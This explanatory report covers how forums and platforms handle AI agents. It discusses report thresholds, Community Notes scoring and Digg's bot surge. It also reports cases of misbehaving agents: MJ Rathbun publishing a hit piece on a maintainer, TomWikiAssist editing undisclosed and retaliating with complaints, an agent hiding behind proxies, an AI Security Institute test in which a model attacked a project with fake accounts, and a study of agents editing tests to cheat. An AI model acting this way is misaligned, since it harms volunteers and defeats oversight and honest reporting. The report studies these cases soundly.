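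Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent causes the problem. A bystander who sees one person insult another knows whom to address, but with an agent she may not know whether to challenge the account, look for its operator or wait for the platform to detect it. She may also doubt that objecting is worth the trouble, especially if she knows that agents on Moltbook rarely returned to a discussion after somebody challenged them. Participants in *Not All Interventions are Made Equal* felt that intervening even in human harassment seldom made a difference because the "damage had been done".

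On the other hand, members may worry less about hurting an agent's feelings. Someone who would hesitate to embarrass a generous newcomer might correct an agent immediately. This depends on knowing that the account is an agent, so a disclosure label might both inform members and make them more willing to object.

Members could fear retaliation from an agent more or less than from a person. A companion study of camera footage, listed by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), reports a low risk of victimisation for people who step into street conflicts. An agent can't physically hurt anyone, and most presumably won't retaliate. But at least one has publicly attacked a maintainer who rejected its code, and an agent can produce hostile posts much faster than a person can answer them. Even rare cases could discourage volunteers if they become well known.

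Posting a lot can also make an agent easier to catch. If it posts ten dangerous answers, and each independently has the same 39% chance of drawing a response, there is a better than 99% chance that somebody will respond to at least one. But on average about six of the ten would draw no response, and those may still mislead people. Whoever catches one mistake has to check the account's other answers, or alert somebody who will, to protect the people who read them.

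## How individual reports become a collective decision

When a member reports the capacitor answer, it usually stays visible until somebody else acts. On some sites, a volunteer reads each report and decides. On others, software hides a post once enough people have reported it. X uses a formula based on agreement between people who normally disagree. These methods lead to different mistakes, and all of them become less reliable if AI agents can also file reports and cast votes.

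### One report's route through Reddit

If the radio forum were a subreddit, the member reporting the answer would pick a reason from a menu, and the forum's volunteer moderators would decide what to do. Reddit told California's attorney general in a filing for the first half of 2024 that moderators take most community moderation actions without the company's involvement.

The report then joins the moderation queue, which combines users' reports with posts caught by automated filters. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, asked 110 moderators, who together moderated 408 subreddits, how they use the queue. The researchers stopped recruiting early, in late April 2025, because an undisclosed experiment on Reddit users, apparently the Zurich one, was causing widespread distrust.

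Moderators differ in which reports they read first. Of the 106 who used the queue, 56 worked through it in order at least some of the time. Some started with the newest reports because those arguments were still going on, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer. Some put reports from people first, while others began with posts that filters had blocked, since innocent members might be waiting for approval. So how long a dangerous answer stays up depends partly on who is moderating that day.

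One respondent advised new moderators to think like firefighters and look for clusters of alarms, which probably mean a bigger fire. This advice works for a thread full of insults, but the capacitor answer may draw only one report.

A moderator may also spend very little time on each report. One respondent could clear the queue, usually fewer than 150 items, in under ten minutes, which is about four seconds per item for a queue of 150. A moderator can recognise an insult in four seconds, but a polite answer that omits a safety warning will probably look fine. Over 84% of respondents said they at least sometimes leave the queue for more context, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history. In this case the history could mislead them, because it consists mostly of good answers.

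Nearly three-quarters of the moderators had at some point handled a report while a colleague was also handling it, although most said this was rare. Some leave difficult reports for a colleague and don't always tell anyone. This could produce a small-scale bystander effect among the moderators themselves.

Eventually a moderator approves the answer or removes it. Either action clears it from the queue, which annoys moderators who also want to lock the discussion or ban the user. Those extra steps matter more than usual with an AI agent, because removing one answer leaves the account free to post another, and its other bad answers won't be in the queue unless somebody has reported them.

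### How many reports lead to action

Platforms publish how many reports they receive, but few show how often a report leads to action. Bluesky (2026), a social network, received 9.97 million reports in 2025 from 1.24 million people, about 3% of its users, and removed 2.45 million posts and accounts. These totals don't show what share of reports led to a removal, because Bluesky's software removes some material that nobody has reported, and many people may report the same account.

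According to Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), the social app received 675,077 reports of discrimination and violence in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2025 and took 475,876 enforcement actions, with an average resolution time of 31 minutes. If each action corresponded to one report, about 70% of the reports led to enforcement.

The nearest equivalent to a hobby forum is the support forum of Discourse, a company that makes forum software. In 2025, its users flagged 2,216 items and its automated systems flagged 1,648 (Discourse, 2026). Moderators or software deleted 1,507 posts and hid 1,289. If each of these posts had been flagged exactly once, between 39% and 72% of flags would have led to action, depending on how many posts were hidden before being deleted. The forum issued only 35 warnings but deleted 1,526 accounts, which suggests that much of the work was removing spammers rather than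 correcting regular members.

A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. After Bluesky began hiding toxic replies behind an extra click, daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. The change probably spared many people from abuse, but because users don't report replies they haven't seen, people may not have written less of it.

### When software counts the reports

A forum without enough moderators can let software hide any post that receives, say, three reports. The trouble is that popular posts collect more reports simply because more people see them. If each of *N* viewers independently has a chance *p* of reporting a post, the chance of at least three reports is:

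*1 − (1 − p)^N − N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) − [N × (N − 1) ÷ 2] × p² × (1 − p)^(N−2)*

The three subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two reports. Suppose that 0.5% of viewers would report a harmless post, perhaps because they dislike its author. With 100 viewers, the software hides the post about 1% of the time. With 1,000 viewers, it hides the same post about 88% of the time.

One remedy is to hide posts based on the rate of reports instead of the number, for example only when at least 2% of a post's viewers report it. The table compares the two rules for the harmless post, the capacitor answer and a piece of blatant abuse. It assumes that 0.25% of readers notice the missing warning and act, as in the earlier example, and that all of them file a report.

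| Post | Viewers who report it | Hidden by three reports, 100 viewers | Hidden by three reports, 1,000 viewers | Hidden by a 2% rate, 1,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but disliked | 0.5% | 1% | 88% | Almost never |
| Capacitor answer | 0.25% | 0.2% | 46% | Almost never |
| Blatant abuse | 5% | 88% | Almost always | Almost always |

The 2% rule protects the harmless post and still catches the abuse, assuming the software checks once, after 1,000 views. If it checked after every view and needed at least three reports, an early cluster of reports would hide the harmless post about 5% of the time. But neither rule can hide the dangerous answer without also hiding the harmless post, because more people object to the post. The number of reports reflects how many people recognise and resent something, and a polite agent's mistakes may attract less resentment than an unpopular opinion.

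### Track records and human review

A forum can learn more from the same reports by considering who sent them. Suppose it weights each report by the share of the sender's past reports that moderators upheld. A report from a member with 18 of 20 upheld counts as 0.9. Reports from three members who report everything they dislike, and are each right one time in ten, add up to 0.3. If the forum alerts a moderator when the total for a post reaches 0.8, one knowledgeable member's report is enough to flag the capacitor answer, while moderators review the three complaints about the harmless post later.

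X similarly scores people who request corrections to posts, based on how their earlier requests turned out (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). But relying on track records gives newcomers little influence at first, even when they are right. An operator could also have an agent report obvious spam for a month to build up a good record before misusing it. If moderators' decisions have been biased, the scores will reward people who share the bias.

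Human review is the most direct remedy for mass reporting. Bluesky says that a moderator reviews each report, and that reporting the same content repeatedly doesn't speed up the review. This removes much of the advantage of sending a hundred reports, but the post stays up while it awaits review.

Bluesky uses a compromise for user-made lists, which people sometimes give abusive names. A single report prompts software to check the title and description, and if they are plainly toxic, the list is hidden from everyone except its creator, who can change the wording and appeal. On the radio forum, a report from a trusted member could likewise put a warning above the answer until a moderator had read it. A mistaken warning would do much less harm than a mistaken deletion, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

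### False reports and fake accounts

All these calculations assume that people report independently. If three reports hide a post, anyone with three accounts can hide any post. Under a 2% rule, an attacker needs up to 20 accounts to hide a post with 1,000 viewers, but that is still a small number for somebody running AI agents. The agents could also give each account a plausible history of ordinary posts. An operator might use such accounts to protect an agent by reporting the members who criticise it.

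It is hard to measure how common this is. On Bluesky, 72.9% of the accounts that users reported in 2025 received more than one report. Some had broken the rules repeatedly, some were merely controversial, and some were the targets of coordinated campaigns, which Bluesky prohibits when they aim to silence permitted speech. A moderator looking at twenty complaints about an account can't easily tell which kind it is. A few moderators whom Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed asked Reddit for help with this, such as software that groups related reports or reveals more about who sent them.

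Closing fake accounts only helps until their owners open new ones. Bluesky permanently removed 14,659 accounts in 2025 because their users had returned after an earlier ban, and that figure excludes any it didn't detect.

### The relaunch of Digg

Votes are vulnerable in the same way, and this vulnerability contributed to Digg's closure in 2026. Digg, founded in 2004, shows people links that other members have voted for. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian and relaunched it that January. By mid-March, Digg had cut its staff to a small core and closed the site, describing the closure as temporary.

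*Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (Singh, 2026) reports that chief executive Justin Mezzell blamed an "unprecedented" influx of sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts, which had undermined the votes and other activity that Digg relied on. He argued that a community platform has no foundation if nobody can trust that activity. But he also admitted that Digg had failed to find product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted what it offered. The company said it had underestimated people's loyalty to the communities they already had, in a passage reproduced in *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (disassociated, 2026).

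A company that is laying people off has an obvious reason to blame attackers. Still, manipulated rankings would have given members a reason to leave, and a shortage of members would have made manipulation easier. If a link attracts 20 real votes, 30 fake ones outnumber them. On an established site where the same link gets 2,000 real votes, those 30 would be about 1.5% of the total.

What happened at Digg is fairly good evidence that automated accounts can ruin the voting on a young site, but weak evidence that they could bring down a healthy one. Most hobby forums are small, and closer in size to Digg than to Reddit.

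### How Community Notes looks for agreement

X tries to make manipulation harder by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. In its Community Notes system, volunteers rate one another's corrections, called notes, as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough. An early version required only that 84% of ratings be positive, and outside researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse it.

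Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, a method called matrix factorisation. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

*predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)*

- *μ* is how generous raters are in general.
- *i_u* is how much more generous this particular rater is.
- *i_n* is how helpful the note is once the other terms have been taken into account. This is the note's score.
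- *f_u* and *f_n* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash.

The software infers each person's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who tend to agree with each other get similar values. In practice, these viewpoints largely follow the political left and right.

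Suppose every rater has a baseline (*μ* + *i_u*) of 0.5, and raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. One camp rates a note as 1 (helpful) and the other rates it as 0. A note viewpoint of 0.5 fits these ratings exactly, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note's score, *i_n*, is therefore zero, and would be even if its supporters supplied 90% of the ratings. Now suppose both camps give another note an average of 0.95. A difference in viewpoint can't explain approval from both sides, so *i_n* has to be about 0.45.

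To publish a note, X's main model requires an *i_n* of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions. It also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the model in effect starts each note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness:

*i_n = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)*

Here *k* is the number of real ratings and *r* is their average after subtracting the other terms. The note with an average of 0.45 would need 72 ratings to reach 0.40. This keeps X from publishing a note because of a few lucky or dishonest ratings, but many good notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the model's other conditions and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after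 the first day.

Members of a radio forum may divide over whether they welcome AI, even if they have no obvious political divide. If both camps say that an account is giving dangerous advice, that is better evidence than the same number of complaints from people who object to every agent. A moderator can apply this principle without any mathematics. The full method would probably not work on a small forum, because it needs many people who have rated the same things. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both camps may lack the knowledge to judge advice about capacitors.

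### Accuracy, delay and effect

The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate, at least on subjects with good sources. Miller and colleagues cite an examination of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But according to Laprevotte, X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

Studies have found that a published note reduces further resharing of a misleading post by 45% to 62%. But about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by the time the note appears. If resharing follows the same pattern, a note prevents only about 9% to 12% of all reshares. One of the studies also found that a note roughly doubles the odds that a post is deleted by its author, so public correction can change the author's behavior as well as readers' beliefs.

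Publishing notes sooner would help, but could make the system easier to exploit. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, including raters with strong views. The note must also still qualify after one more hostile rating is added. On 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 notes beyond the 91,670 that X published. For notes that X published and the rule would also have published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Raters whom X had selected at random gave the additional notes 86% positive ratings for helpfulness, compared with 91% for the notes X published.

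Laprevotte also tested how easily dishonest raters could interfere. Under X's current system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4.0% of their targets published. With the new rule added, the single account could suppress only 5.6%, but the five accounts could get 17.7% published. These are tests on past data, not observed attacks. They suggest that requiring broad agreement stops false accusations much better than it protects true ones from people who want to bury them.

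### When AI agents write the notes

Since September 2025, AI agents have written Community Notes as well. X lets outside developers run AI writers, but each must first pass quality checks on its 50 most recent notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its net success rate, which is the number of notes people judge helpful minus the number they judge unhelpful, divided by all the notes that count towards the limit. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that reaches 20% may submit 500. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 submitted notes to raters, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote.

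This is a rare case in which ordinary members' judgments automatically determine how much an AI agent may do. It works because every writer is registered, has a verified phone number and can post only through a channel that X controls. An agent that opens an ordinary forum account is subject to none of these controls.

The best evidence on quality comes from a field test between November 2025 and January 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes from their AI writer with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. Raters on the left and right also preferred them on average, though the advantage was smaller on the right. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language, and were about equally likely to call either kind incorrect.

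X nevertheless published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer usually started later, because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and its notes received fewer ratings. It also misjudged when a correction was needed. In ratings that were at least partly critical, users called AI notes unnecessary 37% of the time, often because the AI had taken a joke literally, compared with 26% for human notes.

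AI notes have since become much more common. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, X's parent company, report that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a published note, only AI had proposed notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another process X has introduced, in which an AI drafts a note after someone flags a post, and people then rate the note.

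People still decide which notes appear, so the final judgment remains independent of the AI, but the choice of what to judge is less independent. When several volunteers write notes about the same post, one may spot what the others missed. If one AI system writes over half of the notes readers see, what it tends to miss can affect thousands of posts at once. Miller and colleagues infer from the absence of human alternatives that contributors were satisfied with the AI note, but some may have seen that a note existed and moved on.

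SpaceXAI also trained its writer on what raters had previously found helpful, and software discards drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. This should produce better notes as long as raters reward accuracy. If they also reward a confident tone or a familiar source, the writer will learn to use those too, and approval will gradually become weaker evidence that a note is true. Li and Bakker's results give no sign of this, but they tested a different system for only three months.

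The SpaceXAI writer also gives the earliest raters more influence. To save volunteers' time, it deletes its own notes when they seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. As a result, it uses just 22% of all ratings. However, a few hostile early raters might be able to get a good note withdrawn before most raters have seen it.

### Complaints about robots and driverless cars

On a street, residents can often skip this process because delivery robots and driverless cars are easy to recognise and usually carry a company's name. A resident doesn't have to convince anyone that a machine caused the problem and, unlike a member of the radio forum, she knows whom to contact.

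In the summer of 2024, people living beside a parking lot in San Francisco woke at night to driverless Waymo cars honking at each other. The cars were designed to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, which made sense in traffic but made them honk constantly as they manoeuvred around the lot. Residents complained, one of them streamed the lot live online, and journalists picked up the story. Waymo then changed the software, which could fix every car in the lot at once, and the neighbours could hear whether the change had worked.

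Residents who object to the machines being there at all usually need the authorities to act. In 2017 pedestrian advocates in San Francisco supported a ban on delivery robots on pavements. The Board of Supervisors instead allowed testing in less busy areas, with a limit of three robots per company and nine across the city.

These two cases can't show how often complaints succeed. The honking was also unusually easy to prove because everybody nearby could hear it. A complaint would be harder to prove against a robot that occasionally misjudges a kerb or an agent that occasionally omits a safety warning.

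## How agents and their operators respond to sanctions

Suppose the radio forum's moderators delete the capacitor answer and warn that they will ban the account if it gives dangerous advice again. A human newcomer might feel embarrassed, worry about what the regulars think, or not want to lose access to the forum. An AI agent may have no such reasons to change, and its operator may never see the warning. In the few cases with a detailed public record, volunteers usually stopped the agent on their own site but had much less control over what it did next.

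### Why sanctions work on people

Sanctions restrain people in several ways. Shame can work even if nobody else knows about the offence. A damaged reputation leads other people to stop trusting or helping the offender. Exclusion takes away something the offender wanted and makes it harder to offend again in the same place. A mild sanction, such as a warning, is sometimes enough because it implies that a worse one may follow.

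In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, uses a news site's error to show how reputation can hold people accountable. In February 2026, Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had attacked him online a few days earlier, and the article attributed quotations to him that an AI had invented. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, more than 1,300 comments followed, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the site and the reporter needed to win back their trust. Shambaugh argues that the same pressure can't correct an agent, because nobody can trace it and its operator can edit or copy it at will.

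Shambaugh's argument is about the agent, but sanctions may still affect its operator or the company that developed its model.

| What restrains people | The agent | Its operator | The developer of its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | Nothing shows that agents feel it, though they can write apologies | Possible, if the operator learns of the complaint | Possible for staff who learn of it |
| Reputation | Belongs to an account name that the operator can abandon | At risk only if people know who the operator is | At risk if people know which model the agent uses |
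| Exclusion | Ends one account's access | The operator can open another account | Hardly affects a company with many other customers |
| Fear of worse | Matters only if the threat is in the text that the model processes | Works if somebody can find the operator | Works mainly through customers and the law |

Exclusion is the only sanction that works even if the agent doesn't change. Other sanctions require the agent to process them and retain some record of them. An agent that runs on OpenClaw starts each session with no memory of the last one, except for what is in its files. A moderator's warning can affect the rest of the current session, but it can affect later sessions only if the agent or its operator writes it into a file. It would affect other people's agents only if the developer changed the model itself, and one forum's complaint is unlikely to cause that.

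### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors tried several sanctions on a single account. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* dates the account's first edits to the first week of that month. Editors flagged its articles on 6 March, which would mean they caught it within a week.

The agent wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its several new articles included one about a site for public wagers on the future, which was competent enough to pass a casual review. But volunteers check every new article, and they recognised the writing as AI-generated. Wikipedia's rules on bots had not led the agent to disclose that it was an AI, but ForkLog reports that it admitted this immediately when an editor called SecretSpectre contacted it. The agent then put a notice on its user page in which it disclosed this and took responsibility for checking its sources.

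The agent had still broken those rules by editing without approval, and had also broken the guideline against generating new articles with a language model. An editor responded by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in Claude, the Anthropic model behind the agent. This can work because any text an agent reads, including a stranger's message on a talk page, becomes part of the model's input. The agent went silent, and Ilyas Lebleu, who also proposed Wikipedia's guideline on AI-written text, then blocked the account.

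Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page. Less than a week later, Lebleu used that page to ask what the agent was for, in case it was still running. It replied at length the next day and gave the full name of a person who it said was its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids people to reveal other users' identities, but it was unclear who had broken that rule, or whether the name was correct.

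Another editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's rule on civility because an editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for robots, the rule on harassment because of the string, and the rule on personal attacks because editors had asked about its operator. The block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. The editors revoked its access to the talk page.

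The agent then posted on sites that Wikipedia's editors didn't control. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it complained that editors had questioned "whether I was real enough to have made those choices". It called the block itself fair but didn't mention the complaint it had filed. It also warned other agents on Moltbook about the string, and one replied with sympathetic advice.

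The editor whom the agent had accused later found evidence in the public history of its code that the operator had changed the code between the two uses of the string. If so, the operator responded to the sanction by making the agent immune to it. The string can also stop chatbots other than its target. Commenters on Shambaugh's blog reported that people had scattered it through the other agent's pages too, which would explain why some chatbots refused to continue when he asked them to research the attack on him.

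Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial software company, confirmed that he ran TomWikiAssist. According to Gizmodo, he told 404 Media that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding them. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* recounts that when Nieman Lab asked him about the ban, he didn't see the big deal and suggested that the community was burying its head in the sand. The sanctions don't seem to have persuaded him that he had done anything wrong.

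### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

The agent that attacked Shambaugh used the name MJ Rathbun and also ran on OpenClaw. Longterm Wiki dates its account on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers manage their code, to 31 January 2026. On 10 February the agent proposed a change to matplotlib that, by its own measurements, cut the time for one operation by 36%.

Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had set the task aside for beginners. He had found the improvement himself, and he spent longer describing and testing it than writing the code would have taken, so that a new programmer would have something useful to learn on. The project also required a person to be involved in every new contribution, to limit the work for volunteers. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine to be worth making.

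The agent responded by researching Shambaugh. It found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted, and on 11 February it published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, prejudice and insecurity. It then linked to the post in a comment on its closed proposal. According to Shambaugh, the post presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere online.

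*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log that the agent kept in its files and also posted on its blog, lists lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". At that point, rejection had not discouraged the agent. Its planned next steps included watching whether Shambaugh responded, appealing to the other maintainers, and recording future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

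GitHub users gave the agent's comment 245 thumbs down and 7 thumbs up. Shambaugh wrote that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how the situation developed. He also told the agent that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. The maintainers locked the discussion as the dispute spread, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*.

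Readers elsewhere were less united. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is only his impression, but it suggests that an agent can use publicity against the volunteer who sanctions it, since many readers will see only one side.

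The agent then published an apology promising to "do better about reading project policies before contributing" (quoted in DeepakNess), but it didn't take down the attack. Willison (2026) observed that the agent still appeared to be "running riot across a whole set of open source projects" and blogging about it. Shambaugh knows of no later attacks on other people, so its conduct may have improved in that respect. The apology is weak evidence of this, however, because a language model can write a convincing one whether or not its behaviour will change.

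### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment whose job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to blog frequently, check GitHub for replies and deal with them by itself. When the agent told the operator about a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

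The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The agent later wrote that it had also received guidance to work things out with maintainers and not waste resources on arguing. But the same comment gave a confused account of who had deployed the agent, so its account of the agent's instructions may be wrong.

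The personality file the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let people or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be "an asshole". The file is short and contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The agent could edit it, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added. An agent that follows such instructions may treat a moderator's objection as something to resist.

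Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the GitHub record, which shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. The agent also did its research and wrote long posts faster than a person could have by hand. This evidence makes it very likely that software wrote the attack, but it doesn't rule out a short message from the operator prompting it.

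The TomWikiAssist case is just as hard to interpret. According to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*, Jacobs said he might have suggested that the agent write about what had happened. The agent's blog posts are therefore poor evidence that agents retaliate on their own initiative. The table separates the main steps in the two cases.

| What happened | Signs that the agent acted alone | Signs of the operator's influence |
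|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist wrote articles | It wrote that it had chosen the subjects | Jacobs deployed it to fill gaps in Wikipedia |
| TomWikiAssist complained about editors | Nobody has reported a specific instruction | Somebody changed its code between the two uses of the string |
| TomWikiAssist posted on other sites | The posts present themselves as its own | Jacobs said he might have suggested writing about the episode |
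| MJ Rathbun proposed code | It managed its own schedule and chose projects | The operator gave it this job |
| MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh | Its speed and regular activity; the operator's denial | Orders to blog and to answer critics itself; a combative personality file |
| MJ Rathbun apologised | The apology came during the same 59 hours | The operator says it received an instruction to be more professional |

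The apology shows why the distinction matters for oversight. The maintainers' objections may have changed the agent's behaviour directly, or the agent may have reported them to its operator, whose brief instruction then changed its behaviour. The objections had some effect either way, but the indirect route would fail if the operator never answered.

MJ Rathbun's operator finally stopped it. Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, and the agent's profile then carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely". Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator was deleting the machines the agent ran on. By then the story had spread widely, and publicity may have made the operator more willing to act. The operator's apology was still conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source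 developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize".

### Agents that ignore warnings or hide

On 19 March 2026, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles. It ignored warnings instead of arguing, then stopped editing, and editors blocked it. It had connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Editors would therefore have had trouble recognising the same operator under a new name, and they can't conclude that the agent stopped editing Wikipedia just because this account did.

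*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately.

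Cases that reach the news are a biased sample. An agent that accepts a rejection and moves on gives nobody a reason to write about it, and a hidden agent may never be noticed. TomWikiAssist and MJ Rathbun show that retaliation can happen, but two reported cases aren't enough to estimate its frequency. Even a single attack can be a burden for a volunteer. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply to protect his reputation, and he points out that he was unusually well prepared because he already understood how such agents work.

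### Learning from another agent's example

Sanctions can also influence those who see someone else sanctioned. No experiment has tested this on agents in a real community, but *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested the similar question of whether agents follow a teammate's good or bad example.

Researchers formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model, and controlled the fourth member themselves. They tested seven models. Each agent had to write a short piece of code that would pass five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. In one task, for example, the agent had to identify leap years, but one test wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by making its code return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. To add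 pressure, the researchers told every agent that it had already failed three times.

After all three agents had run the tests, the fourth member either posted in the team chat or, as a baseline, stayed silent. When it posted, it said either that it had cheated and that everyone did so with such tests, or that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report.

| Model | Cheated with a silent peer | Cheated with an honest peer | Cheated with a cheating peer |
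|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The odds ratios suggest larger effects than the differences in the bottom row do. An odds ratio compares the odds of cheating in two conditions, where the odds are the chance that an agent cheats divided by the chance that it doesn't. Ozer and colleagues estimated odds ratios of 1.96 for a cheating peer and 0.35 for an honest one, both relative to a silent peer. An agent with a 50% chance of cheating beside a silent peer would therefore have about a 66% chance beside a cheating peer and a 26% chance beside an honest one.

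Odds ratios calculated directly from the bottom row are only 1.16 and 0.74. The published figures are further from 1 because the researchers compared agents that used the same model and worked on the same task. Models that always or never cheat show no variation and contribute nothing to the estimate, so it describes only the models whose behaviour could still be influenced.

Much of the effect came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each condition included 420 agents. Compared with the silent-peer condition, 14 more agents cheated when their peer cheated, and 30 fewer cheated when their peer was honest. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for 12 of the 14 and 20 of the 30. The results show that a peer's example can strongly influence an agent, but not every agent should be expected to respond this way.

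Timing explains some of the differences. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's code already contained the wrong answer before the peer posted, and none of its agents read the peer's message. The two Claude models read it in more than 90% of cases and still never cheated. This suggests that, on the radio forum, an example of a properly disclosed, carefully checked answer is most useful where an agent will read it before writing its own.

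The cheating peer also gave other agents an excuse. When the peer described cheating as normal practice, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described it that way too, compared with 3.4% when the peer said nothing. Some wrote of a "team norm" after seeing only one message. By analogy, a rule-breaking post left on a forum may lead other agents to treat the behaviour as acceptable there, which is a reason to delete it even when the deletion won't change its author's behaviour.

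None of this is direct evidence about punishment, because the peer that cheated suffered no penalty and no agent learned what would happen if it cheated too. The effect of an honest peer also may not extend to groups of unrelated agents. In 60 additional teams whose members ran on models from different companies, 65% of agents cheated with an honest peer and 60% with a silent one. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive only, but a public forum resembles the mixed teams more than the uniform ones.

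### Announced monitoring and reports of the cheating peer

The researchers told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. All the agents had orders not to discuss their tasks with each other, but 6.3% of those who knew about the auditor posted about their own task, compared with 3.2% of the others. The researchers had expected the first group to obey more often.

One possible reason is that some agents treated the auditor as a person who could fix the problem. Most of the posts pointed out the contradictory test, and 12 addressed "the team lead". If this explanation is right, announcing that moderators read a channel might encourage agents to raise problems there, even where the rules require them to keep quiet. However, only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted, and most of those ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

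Cheating was also slightly less common in the monitored teams, at about 59% compared with 64%. This is only weak evidence that monitoring deters agents, because the announcement covered the chat but not the code, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

Agents seldom confronted the peer that cheated. Of the 420 agents in those teams, 332 read the peer's confession, but only two replied to the peer directly and urged it to tell its user. Agents were more likely to report the cheating to the user themselves. In their final reports, 31.0% of the agents that knew about the auditor mentioned the cheating, compared with 29.0% of those that didn't know, a difference that was not statistically significant.

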